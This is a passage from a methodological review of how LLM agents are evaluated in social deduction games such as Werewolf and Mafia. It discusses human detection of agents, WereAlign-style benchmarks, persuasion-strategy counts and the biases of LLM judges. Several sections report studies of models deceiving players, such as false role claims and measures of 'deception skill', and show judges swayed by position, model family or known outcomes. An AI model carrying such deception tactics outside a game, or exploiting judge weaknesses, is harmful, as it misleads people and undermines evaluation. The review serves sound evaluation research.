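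The students seem to have improved by using information unavailable to the agents, which rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of chat messages, and by coordinating votes, which rose from 12.6% to 24.4%. One student asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Another asked how many people were in the chat and found that the agents would answer six, while the students knew that only three players were human.

Only someone in the game can ask such questions, but reading a log has advantages. Two researchers who later read the full transcripts identified the agents with about 92% accuracy for both days of play. They had more time than the students and were already familiar with the agents. Their steady accuracy suggests that the agents had not simply become easier to detect on the second day.

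Any detection rate therefore depends on how much practice the judges have had and on what they can ask. Schumacher and colleagues add that players who expect machines are more suspicious than people in an ordinary chat, and that majority voting may encourage players to follow the group. In Werewolf, a player who spends the discussion testing who is a machine also has less time to work out who is a wolf. A question about the colour of the wall may expose an agent immediately, but the answer does not show whether the agent can argue or lie well.

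### When and how much agents speak

Most Werewolf programs make agents speak in a fixed or random order. In a group chat, people decide when to speak, and staying quiet can look suspicious. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) identifies this difference as a major obstacle to directly comparing agents' and people's performance.

Eckhaus and colleagues designed their agent for an open chat. The program repeatedly prompts a language model to decide whether to speak now, and if it decides to speak, a second prompt generates the message. The first prompt changes with the agent's share of the conversation. With eight active players, for example, the prompt encourages the agent to speak more if it has sent less than an eighth of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. Before posting a message, the program waits about one second per word to imitate typing.

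| Average per player | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in each daytime discussion | 4.54 | 4.28 |
| Words per message | 4.19 | 10.67 |
| Different words used in a game | 31.56 | 66.67 |
| Repeated messages in a game | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The agent sent about as many messages as people did, at similar but slightly less varied intervals. The number of messages was similar partly because the prompts steered the agent towards an equal share. This shows that the simple rule works, but not that the model has a good sense of when to speak.

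The Mafia agent's messages were much longer than people's, even though its prompt asked for short, informal ones. In a sample game from He and colleagues, a person's entire opening statement was "I am an uninformed villager." A simple classifier separated the Mafia agent's messages from people's almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. Human players were less accurate, so they may have missed the differences the classifier detected or not known how to interpret them.

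After learning which player was the agent, people rated its timing 3.19 out of 5, the relevance of its messages 2.99, and its similarity to a human 2.63. This order fits the finding that the agent's timing was more human than its language. The scores themselves are less reliable because people knew they were rating a machine. Collecting the ratings before the reveal would have avoided this problem.

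Speaking a lot appeared risky, since the players voted out were often those who had sent the most messages that day. Eckhaus and colleagues take this as support for an agent that avoids extremes. But players under suspicion have more accusations to answer, so the suspicion may have caused the talking. To find out, researchers could randomly assign how often the agent speaks in each game.

Eckhaus and colleagues' agent decides whether to speak before it generates a message. Tanaka and colleagues built an agent for AIWolfDial's 2026 anytime track, where each agent can speak up to four times in ten minutes. Their agent generates a thought first, then judges whether it is worth saying. If another player is expected to reply, the agent interrupts only for a considered thought that scores at least 4.3 out of 5. For comparison, they also built a simpler version that considers only whose turn it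 seems to be. It replies when addressed and speaks 30% of the time when nobody in particular is due to talk.

The ten people who compared the two versions watched replays at the original speed and did not play. They gave the full version an average of 3.9 out of 7 for the timing of speech and silence, compared with 3.3 for the stripped-down one. For how engaged the players seemed, the averages were 5.0 and 4.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. The viewers' comments suggest what to fix. Viewers complained about long silences in the stripped-down version, and their most common complaint about the full one was that players left questions unanswered. Eger and Martens's players had made a similar complaint seven years earlier.

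Tanaka and colleagues suspect the extra thinking causes the problem. The full version makes five requests to a language model each time something prompts it to consider speaking, and the stripped-down version makes two. By the time the agent finishes thinking, the right moment to answer may have passed. The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, because the extra steps also change what the agent says, and several viewers praised its arguments.

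Slow replies can also make an agent look more deceptive than it is. In one of the replayed games, a player asked George, a werewolf, why he thought an accuser was lying and whom he would vote for. George's next message appeared 0.2 seconds later and did not answer, but asked another player to explain herself. The agent had written the message without seeing the question, but George looks like a guilty player changing the subject.

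## Comparing agents with recorded human play

Games with people take a long time to arrange, but researchers can reuse a recording of a past game for every new agent. They stop the recording at some point, give the agent what was known then, and compare its choice with what a skilled player said or did next. The player's choice is the reference, so nobody has to judge how well the agent played.

Song and colleagues object to human ratings as subjective. They collected recorded games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf programme, into a dataset called WereBench, and used it to build WereAlign, a detailed test that compares agents with the human players.

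### From television to test questions

WereBench covers more than 100 hours of video from more than 80 games, played by 48 people under 15 sets of rules. Annotators cut the advertisements, and speech recognition software transcribed the rest. The annotators matched each speech to a player, using name plates and seating order, and reconstructed the votes and night actions. In a four-hour sample, the software got 8.1% of words wrong, and correction with a special word list reduced this to 4.9%. The transcripts reportedly contain 32.4 million tokens, which is hard to believe because 100 hours of video would then average about 90 tokens of speech per second.

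Next, the annotators marked decisive moments involving the most valuable player (MVP), such as an important role claim or a change of vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote questions for these moments from the MVP's point of view, using the rules, the public record and the speeches up to that point. The annotators had drafted five examples of each question type for it to follow.

Each question has nine options. The correct one restates what the MVP said or did next as a general action, such as challenging a seer's claim by pointing to the first day's votes. This stops a model from finding the answer by matching words. Gemini wrote the wrong options in two ways. For some, it changed the situation by altering a player's role, hiding an important clue or switching sides, and then worked out the best move. For others, it reasoned like a biased player who, for example, trusts somebody for being friendly.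 People then checked the options.

One published question, simplified here, is which strategy best serves the wolves in the following game. A wolf can end the day immediately by revealing itself and leaving. Nine players remain: three wolves, the seer, the guard and four villagers. The seer has accused Player 7, a special wolf who can kill two players a night once it is the only wolf left. Player 7 replies that if the accusation were true, the wolves could already win by revealing themselves, and dares them to do it and kill Player 11.

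- Hint that a partner should end the day now, and point out the seer and the guard as targets.
- Demand that a partner end the day now, and use an earlier wolf's exit to frame the seer.
- Attack Player 6 over an old theory about who the wolves are.
- Distract the village by dwelling on the witch's poisoning of an innocent player.

The first option is correct, because the dare is a coded instruction. If one partner ends the day now, the wolves can kill somebody that night. If the other partner ends the next day too, Player 7 is alone and can kill two more. The wolves get three kills before the village can vote anybody out.

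The question is hard, but the published context already includes Player 7's speech, so a model only has to recognise a clever plan, which is easier than thinking of one.

Gemini's instructions also show that the five question types have different kinds of correct answer:

| Question type | What the model has to work out | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role inference | Who a player really is | The player's true role |
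| Strategic judgement | The best move for its side | What actually happened next |
| Deception reasoning | What is wrong with a statement | A logical error or a conflict with the facts |
| Persuasive statements | Why a player said something | The motive that best fits the situation |
| Counterfactual trade-off | What an action leads to | The consequence that followed in the game |

Two of the names are misleading. The "persuasive statements" questions test whether a model can infer other people's motives and don't require it to persuade anyone. According to its instructions, "counterfactual trade-off" is about the results of real actions, although some of the published examples are about what would have happened otherwise.

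WereAlign also has two tasks without written options. In one, the model votes and scores a point if it picks the same player that the winning side's MVP voted for. In the other, it names the players it thinks are on the opposing side, and a program compares its list with the true roles.

### How the models scored

Song and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025. The table gives the percentage correct for five of them and the average for all 15:

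| Model | Role inference | Strategic judgement | Deception reasoning | Persuasive statements | Counterfactual trade-off | Same vote as MVP | Opponents named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 77 | 70 | 88 | 64 | 73 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 54 | 78 | 56 | 64 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 66 | 53 | 80 | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 48 | 69 | 50 | 79 | 52 | 78 | 58 |
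| GPT-5 nano | 28 | 38 | 23 | 35 | 34 | 36 | 50 |
| Average of 15 | 44 | 59 | 46 | 62 | 45 | 55 | 49 |

Song and colleagues conclude that models are weakest at deception and counterfactual reasoning, but the models' average score for role inference is just as low. They also describe GPT-5 nano's overall score of 31.7% as close to random. Guessing among nine options would give about 11%, so the model did nearly three times as well as chance.

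The results are hard to interpret because they include no scores for people. If experienced players chose the listed answer 95% of the time, Gemini's average of 72% would be poor. If they chose it only 60% of the time, because experts often disagree, 72% would be better than the expert average.

With a fixed set of answers, researchers can change the wording of a game and see whether a model's choices change. Song and colleagues rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries to test whether persuasive wording was leading models to make bad decisions. The combined score for votes and opponents rose by about three points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, but both models' scores on the multiple-choice questions fell by about three points. Some models' scores vary by a similar amount between repeated runs, so these changes are weak evidence that persuasive wording misled the models.

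### Is this more objective than a rating?

Song and colleagues describe their method as more accurate and consistent than human ratings. The scoring is consistent because a program only checks which option the model picked. Its accuracy depends on whether the listed answer is the best one, and they offer little evidence that it is.

Two annotators independently labeled a tenth of the material and agreed almost perfectly on who was speaking and what happened in the game, with kappas of 0.97 and 0.93. This does not show that two experts would agree on the best strategy.

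The winning side's MVP can also make a poor choice and win anyway, so using that player as the reference introduces outcome bias. In the five-player example, the wolf side won, so an annotator might treat Ben's weak argument against Ana as the move to copy. Role inference has a related problem. One question is which role a speech "most powerfully" suggests, but Gemini's instructions make the speaker's true role the correct answer. A model would therefore get no credit for drawing the most reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence.

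Some questions seem to have more than one good answer. In one, the last wolf faces the witch, the guard and a villager. One option is to pose as a villager and attack the witch for poisoning somebody unreasonably. Another is to take the same pose but attack the flaws in her speech. A skilled player might do either, or both in the same speech, but a model can get credit for only one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on the multiple-choice questions is also suspect because it wrote the questions and options. It scored about 11 points higher than the next model on these questions, but it came second at matching the MVP's votes and fifth at naming opponents, two tasks for which it had not written the answers. Its smaller relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came sixth on the multiple-choice questions and twelfth on votes. These differences do not prove that the Gemini models had an advantage, because the tasks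 require different skills. Questions written by people or by several different models would settle whether they did.

The test's most important limit for studying communication is that no model had to write a speech. In a real game, an agent has to think of a move without a list of options, then word it so that other players believe it. A model could choose "cast doubt on the seer" every time and still write the courteous speech that gave Ben away. WereAlign therefore measures how well models understand skilled play, but not how well they would talk.

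Song and colleagues could answer several of these objections by asking experienced players to take the test without knowing what the MVP did. The players' scores would provide the missing human baseline. Where the players disagreed on a question, the researchers could accept several answers or drop the question.

### Matching experts' votes in Secret Hitler

Votes are easier to compare than speeches because an agent's vote either matches the person's or does not. *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (Bauer, 2025) compares agents' votes with people's in Secret Hitler. In each round, a president nominates a chancellor, and everybody votes yes or no on the pair. If the vote passes, the two choose a policy in secret.

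Bauer collected about 1,000 games, most of them with seven players, from a website where people play competitively. The agents replayed one round near the end of a game, and Bauer compared their decisions with those of the experienced players. He counted a vote only if the proposed government matched the original one, by party in one version of the comparison and by role in the other. The table uses the party version.

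| Agent | Nominated the same person | Nominated someone from the same party | Cast the same vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 23.9% | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15.0% | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 45.2% | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 8.3% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

In his summary, Bauer compares the rule-based program's 86.7% with Llama's 59.7%. He calls the model Llama 3.1 70B there, but the results list it as Llama 3.3 70B. He concludes that language models cannot yet outperform rule-based agents at critical decisions.

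The program may have scored well because its rules make it vote yes so often. Its liberals always vote yes, and its fascists vote yes whenever one of them is in the proposed government. Secret Hitler nearly always ends in a round when a majority votes to approve the government. If Bauer replayed those final rounds, a player who votes yes almost automatically would match most of the human votes without understanding the game. Llama 3.3 70B would do worse simply because it was more cautious. In Bauer's other games, it approved only 43.7% of governments from the eighth round on. An agent that always votes yes would have been a better baseline than one that votes at random.

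The program has no such advantage when it nominates a chancellor, and its lead mostly disappears. It picked the same person as the expert more often than the models did, but Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more likely to pick somebody from the same party as the expert's choice. Every agent's rate of matching the party was within about five points of random choice. The random agent picked the same person only 8.3% of the time, which is oddly low because a random choice among six other players should match at least one time in six. The sample may have been small, or something may have gone wrong in the replay.

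Bauer also found that games with a language model lasted about 8 rounds on average, while games between people lasted 12.9. He attributes the difference partly to the models' readiness to agree. Gemma 3 12B, for example, voted yes 94.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people. But each game with a model had five players, and four of them were simple programs that acted on reputation scores. Those programs and the smaller group may have affected the length of the games more than the model did.

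### Counting persuasion strategies

Researchers can also compare how often people and agents use different kinds of argument, without matching individual positions. *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides human data for this comparison. The dataset has 199 videos of people playing, nearly all of One Night Werewolf and a few of Avalon. Annotators labelled 26,647 utterances for six strategies. An utterance could have several labels, and about 40% had none.

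| Strategy | Example | Share of utterances | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation | "Who did you rob?" | 15% | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Accusation | "So James might be the werewolf." | 13% | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| Defence | "I think that you accused me of being a Werewolf very quickly." | 12% | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Evidence | "If you swapped these two, he is not the werewolf." | 8% | 0.60 to 0.75 |
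| Call for action | "We shouldn't vote to not kill anyone." | 5% | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Identity declaration | "I was a villager" | 5% | 0.87 to 0.90 |

The two alphas for each strategy come from two sets of videos. Annotators agreed well on questions and role claims, which are easy to recognise. For evidence and defence, the lower alpha falls below the usual minimum of 0.67. All the alphas come from the annotators' training, when they discussed their disagreements and tried again until every alpha passed 0.6. They then labelled the rest of the data independently and may have agreed less.

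Lai and colleagues then tested whether these strategies predict votes. For each pair of players, a simple statistical model used the mix of strategies each had used and the voter's starting role to estimate whether one would vote for the other. Given one pair with a vote and one without, the model would correctly identify which was which 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. How often players accuse, question or defend is therefore a very weak predictor of whom the group votes for. The content and timing of an accusation probably matter much more than the number of accusations.

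A difference in these frequencies between people and agents is thus a difference in style and does not show who plays better. *The Werewolf Among Us* (Jonnalagadda and Jones, 2025) compared these frequencies in 163 of the human games and 19 games between language models in Werewolf Arena. People used a mixture of questions, accusations, defences and role claims, while the models relied overwhelmingly on calls for action, such as urging others to vote.

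The rules could explain much of this. The human games had one discussion and one vote, while the model games had up to eight rounds of discussion, with repeated votes and eliminations. The people's labelled utterances also averaged about 10 words, while a model's speech could run to well over 100 and end with an appeal to work together. Each label counts once, whether it describes all of a short remark or only the last sentence of a long speech.

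Jonnalagadda and Jones acknowledge that the rules differed and say they labelled the models' speeches less thoroughly than Lai and colleagues' annotators had labelled people's. Their published examples include clear labelling mistakes. In one, a player says he is a villager and urges everyone to vote out the werewolves, but the speech is labelled "No Strategy". Another speech is labelled an identity declaration, although the speaker never claims a role.

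They also report that villagers won 57.9% of the model games and 37.4% of the human ones, and suggest that the models coordinate better. There were 19 model games, so the villagers' win rate in them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The two games are also not equally hard for villagers.

Bauer compared how people and models persuade in Secret Hitler, using other categories and having a language model assign the labels. People seemed to appeal more to friendship, authority and past favours, while models appealed more to consistency. But when Bauer checked the labelling model against human labels, its average F1 score was only 0.10. Averaged over the six categories, about 8% of the labels it assigned matched the human ones. He points out that the human labels were themselves inconsistent. The labels are therefore too unreliable to show how people and models differ.

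*Hidden in Plain Text* avoids the problem of different rules by having GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia under rules copied from an existing set of human games. GPT-4 Turbo was given transcripts of 28 of the human games and all the agents' games, with the roles hidden, and predicted who the two mafia members were. It correctly identified at least one of them in 52.3% of the agents' games and 58.6% of the human games. The study concludes that the agents deceive better than people do.

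The difference is too small to support that conclusion. The percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, many of which are longer and shorter versions of the same game. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 14 points. The agents averaged 110 words per message and the people 6, so a typical game between agents contained roughly 29,500 words and a typical human game about 430. Mafia players may be harder to identify in so much text even if they lie no better. The detector also relied on other players' accusations, so weak villagers could make the mafia look like skilful liars.

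### Copying expert tactics

Researchers can also use records of expert play to design agents. Okada and Ito drew on studies of experienced players when they designed GPTaku, the AIWolf agent that sometimes falsely claims to be the seer when it plays a villager. One of those studies found that experts use the first day to prepare arguments for the second, while beginners often reach the second day with nothing to base their arguments on.

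Okada and Ito wrote the tactics as flowcharts for each role and had ChatGPT put the chosen moves into words. One tactic is for the second day, when three players remain. A villager who thinks the other two are the werewolf and the possessed claims to be the werewolf, hoping that the possessed will believe it and help vote out the real werewolf. An honest argument would be useless because both opponents want the village to lose.

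In self-play, the agents produced moves that Okada and Ito had not seen from earlier programs. Several players claimed to be the seer on the same day, villagers misled the wolf side with false claims, and agents asked for specific votes and gave reasons. These moves resemble expert play, but they are not surprising, because the agents follow flowcharts in which a villager makes the false claim with a set probability.

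The agent's win rate against other agents stayed low. Okada and Ito say that its false claims sometimes backfired when opponents responded well, and that it often misjudged whether to withdraw one. When others suspected it, it tended to repeat its claim instead of answering them. Okada and Ito did not measure how much each tactic helped or hurt, so the low win rate does not show that the tactics themselves are bad.

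An expert who falsely claims to be the seer has judged that the claim will work on their current opponents at that moment, and can change the story if it fails. GPTaku copied the claim without that judgement. A test that compares single moves with an expert's could give such an agent a high score, because problems appear only when the other players reply.

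## Language models as substitutes for human raters

A 13-player log takes a long time to read, and few people know Werewolf well enough to judge one. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or rank game logs. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) used one to score every player on seven scales across 4,588 games of 22 kinds, including Werewolf, which would be impractical for human raters. Readers can't always tell whether a person or a model produced a score. For example, Zhang and colleagues attribute their ratings to people but also mention a "scalable evaluator".

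### How a judge is prompted

Kano and colleagues publish the prompt that they gave to GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the 2025 AIWolf contest. The first part tells the model that it is an expert at evaluating Werewolf, asks it to be objective, and explains the format of the log. Each line of the log records one event. Ana's opening speech in the five-player example would look roughly like this:

`{"day": 1, "action": "talk", "speaker": "Ana", "text": "I am the seer. I checked Ben, and he is a werewolf."}`

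Other lines record votes, the seer's checks and eliminations. The log also lists every player's role and team name, and a result line names the winning side.

The second part of the prompt contains the characters' profiles, a criterion worded as it was for the human raters, and the log. The model has to rank the players from first to last, without ties. This makes its answers easy to compare with the panel's, but when the model can't tell agents apart, something irrelevant, such as the order of names in the log, could decide their ranks.

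### Checking the judges against the 2025 panel

Both models ranked the same ten logs per track that the four human raters ranked. Kano and colleagues conclude that the two sets of evaluations "correlate well". They give no coefficients, but readers can calculate Spearman's rho from the published average ranks.

For naturalness in the 13-player games, GPT-5's ranking of the 13 entries was much closer to the human panel's than GPT-4o's was. Spearman's rho with the panel was about 0.96 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for GPT-4o, based on squared rank differences that add up to 16 and 213. For example, people gave the entry sunamelli-a an average rank of 4.0, GPT-5 gave it 3.0, and GPT-4o gave it 8.0.

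The same calculation for every criterion gives these values of rho:

| Criterion | GPT-4o, 13 players | GPT-5, 13 players | GPT-4o, 5 players | GPT-5, 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Context | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Consistency | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Actions match talk | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Character | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
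| Team play | 0.67 | 0.95 | – | – |

In the 13-player games, GPT-5's ranking of the agents closely matched the panel's on every criterion, including team play. GPT-4o seems to have agreed with people mainly about which agents were worst, which would make it of little use for choosing between good ones. Without CamelliaDragons and the two copies of mille, GPT-4o's rho falls to -0.29 for naturalness and 0.27 for team play, while GPT-5's is 0.90 for both.

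The thirteen entries came from only six programs, so they are less evidence than they seem. Averaging the copies of each program gives a rho for naturalness of 0.94 for GPT-5 and 0.54 for GPT-4o. With six items, a 95% interval around 0.54 would run from roughly -0.5 to 0.95. The table is good evidence that GPT-5 matched this panel on these agents and that GPT-4o did so much less well, but weak evidence about how either would do with other agents or raters. The model judges and the human raters also saw the same roles and results, so some of their agreement could come from the same hindsight.

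The five-player results suggest that a judge that works for one game size may not work for another. In these games, GPT-4o was nearly as good as GPT-5 on naturalness and slightly better on context. GPT-5 agreed with people less than it had in the larger games, although each figure is based on eight agents, each of which appeared in only six or seven of the ten logs.

GPT-5 also ranked the players in all the available five-player logs. Its order of the eight agents for matching actions to talk became identical to the panel's, but on the context criterion its rank correlation with the panel (rho) fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Much of the disagreement on context concerned Character-Lab, which people had ranked seventh of eight. GPT-5 ranked it third both on the panel's ten logs and on the full set, a consistent difference from human judgment that reading more logs does not correct.

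### Scoring speeches and labelling deception

Cui and colleagues had a language model use a written guide to score single speeches, rather than whole games, on the same six qualities as their three human raters. For the 390 speeches that both had scored, the correlation between the model's scores and the human averages ranged from 0.670 for trust performance to 0.918 for hollow appeals. The model therefore put the speeches in broadly the same order as people did, but these correlations don't measure whether it scored more severely, since lowering all its scores by a point would leave them unchanged.

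Two language models agreed with each other less than three human raters did. The models scored an earlier, larger set of speeches on the four qualities that separate wolves from villagers, and their intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between raters, with a maximum of 1) was between 0.57 and 0.69. The human raters reached 0.90 to 0.95 on their own sample.

Cui and colleagues also reworded the scoring guide and had 200 speeches rescored on eight qualities. The average score moved by 0.176 points on the 0-to-3 scale. Self-reference changed most, with 53 of the 200 scores changing. Topic avoidance changed least, with 8, but this is weak evidence of stability because nearly every speech scores close to zero on it. For self-reference, the average change was 0.27 points, about as large as the gap that human raters found between wolves and villagers. Changes in both directions would mostly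 cancel out in a comparison between the two sides. However, a wording that raised only the wolves' scores could create or hide a gap, so a study that relies on a judge should repeat its main comparison with a second wording.

A language-model judge can also label particular acts. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft and sorted the impostors' behaviour into 23 types, such as inventing an alibi or reporting one's own kill. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, receives the players' roles and the game log, and must support each label with a quotation. It reads the log once for physical behaviour and once for speech. Its agreement with a human annotator (kappa 0.709) came close to the agreement between two humans (0.792).

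That is the most encouraging result for labelling deception in game logs, but the test conditions favoured the judge. The two annotators had developed the game and drawn up the 23 types from the same logs. All the players in those logs used GPT-4.1-mini, but the judge later labelled games played by other models, including copies of itself. The judge also labels only impostors, so we can't tell how often it would call an innocent player's behaviour deceptive.

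Agreement was lower in murder mystery games, in which players with secret backgrounds try to work out who committed a crime. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges on 100 examples of each of two tasks, and kappa between them was 0.58 on one task and 0.47 on the other. The study describes the judges as stable and aligned with people, since their average score also ranked the examples much as human raters did. Even so, with a kappa of 0.47, a researcher who used only one judge could get noticeably different scores depending on which of the three it was.

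### Guessing a speaker's side

Some researchers ask a model to guess who is a wolf, which is useful because the server records the right answer. Cui and colleagues gave five judge models 480 single speeches, half by ordinary wolves and half by ordinary villagers. Each prompt named the model that wrote the speech and included two labelled examples of its speeches from each side, taken from other games. The judges were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

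The least accurate judge, GPT-oss, correctly identified 41% of the wolves and about 80% of the villagers. It tended to call speakers innocent, much as people do when judging whether someone is lying. Without examples, it identified only 15% of the wolves.

These figures don't measure lie detection, since a wolf's speech may be true and a villager's may be mistaken. A judge could recognise a truthful wolf from its vocabulary or from how much time it spends defending itself.

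They don't measure quality either. Ben's courteous speech in the five-player example might sound innocent to a judge that sees only that speech, but it would lose him the game. A seer's loud, suspicious-sounding accusation may be the best move. A wolf has to get somebody else voted out as well as avoid being identified.

*Hidden in Plain Text* treats everything the mafia say as a lie and uses a detector's errors to measure how well they deceive, but its results by day suggest that these errors may depend on more than the mafia's skill at lying. After one day of play, the detector named at least one mafia member in 31.4% of the agents' games, compared with 37.8% expected from random guessing. After three days, it did so in 68.8%. By then the detector had more accusations and votes to go on, and a good liar whose partner has been caught may be easy to find however well they speak.

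### Known biases

Most research on the biases of LLM judges uses news summaries, chatbot answers or other ordinary text. The results are a good reason to test an LLM that judges Werewolf games for bias, but researchers can't use them to predict how large a bias will be on game logs.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model judges favoured answers from their own model family. Judges from four families compared answers to general prompts, and an answer got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. The judges found text from their own family more predictable, which accounted statistically for much of the effect. A judge's higher scores for its own family would not be enough to show this preference, because that family may write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes the same point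 and recommends comparing the judge's scores with a trusted outside judgement.

The AIWolf panel's rankings can serve as that outside judgement. Character-Lab ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5. In the five-player games, GPT-5 gave Character-Lab an average rank of 2.66 for context, nearly a full place better than the panel's 3.62. But GPT-4o ranked it better still, at 2.50, and in the 13-player games GPT-5 ranked Character-Lab's two copies slightly worse than people did. These results don't consistently show favouritism, and one program is too little evidence to settle the question.

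*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges of news summaries chose the longer one in 74% of the comparisons they decided. The figure fell to 57% when all summaries had the same length budget. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two Gemini models favoured padded answers, but Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. AIWolf limits the length of a talk, which leaves less room for this bias than in a game with unlimited speeches.

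Fluency may mislead model judges more in Werewolf, where a polished speech can be a terrible move. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a judge of AI advice that ranked highest the system whose recommendations led to the worst outcomes, because that system prescribed too much in confident prose. The result comes from one family of judges and one task. Researchers could run a simple test in Werewolf by giving a judge pairs of speeches like Ben's two, one clumsy but useful and the other smooth but disastrous, and asking which better serves the wolf.

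Swapping the order of two answers changed which one the language model judged better in 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs, and in 24% to 53% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Letting judges declare a tie, and having them assess each criterion before deciding, reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The AIWolf prompt forbids ties, and Kano and colleagues do not report repeating any ranking with the players in a different order.

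Language-model judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) preferred answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as human, then those labelled as a language model's. Their explanations hardly ever mentioned the labels, so reading them would rarely reveal this bias. AIWolf's logs contain team names, and Cui and colleagues told their judges which model was speaking. Evaluators can easily replace such names with neutral ones.

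Knowing who won may bias a language model judge's ratings. Game logs provide more direct evidence for this bias than for any other, but the evidence is ambiguous. In the games that He, Zhou and Sap studied, the judge saw each game's outcome. When two players in a game had earned different rewards, the judge scored the better-rewarded player higher 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Much of this agreement is automatic, because one of the judge's seven scales measures whether the player achieved their goal. On the other six, which cover qualities such as believability and keeping secrets, the figure was still 81.0%. Better players may really be more believable, or the judge may have marked winners up. He, Zhou and Sap did not have the judge score the same games with the results hidden, which would have separated the two explanations.

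Experiments on other tasks suggest that knowing who won could sway a language model judge. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with tools to check the facts confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but still gave it a failing grade after reading a false verdict from a supposed expert. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether earlier scores influence later ones. In the case where the study tried remedies, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Removing the result from the log is therefore safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

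### Using a judge on unrated logs

A language model judge can save a lot of work if researchers first test it on a sample that people have rated. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a sensible two-step test. It discards judges whose scores correlate poorly with people's, then checks whether the rest agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The average kappa between humans in its data was 0.801, which set the standard for the judges. AIWolf has no such standard because the organisers did not publish how closely their four raters agreed.

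For Werewolf, researchers would have to make this check separately for each criterion and each size of game. The sample should include agents of similar ability, since GPT-4o's results show how much a few very weak entries can make a judge look better than it is. At least two people should rate each log, and neither they nor the judge should see team names or any result the criterion doesn't require. Researchers should repeat the check whenever they change the judge, even if the new model comes from the same company.

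Human ratings of a sample of logs can be used to correct the judge's average on logs that people haven't rated. On the ten five-player logs that people also read, GPT-5 ranked Character-Lab 0.96 places better for context than people did. On the full set, GPT-5 gave the agent an average rank of 2.32. Adding 0.96 gives an estimate of 3.28 for the human panel's average, which would move Character-Lab from third place into the lower half of the field if the other agents' averages stayed the same. The other agents' averages need the same correction before they can be compared, and Character-Lab's correction is based on only six games. Having people rate another twenty of its games would probably improve the estimate more than having GPT-5 rate another thousand.
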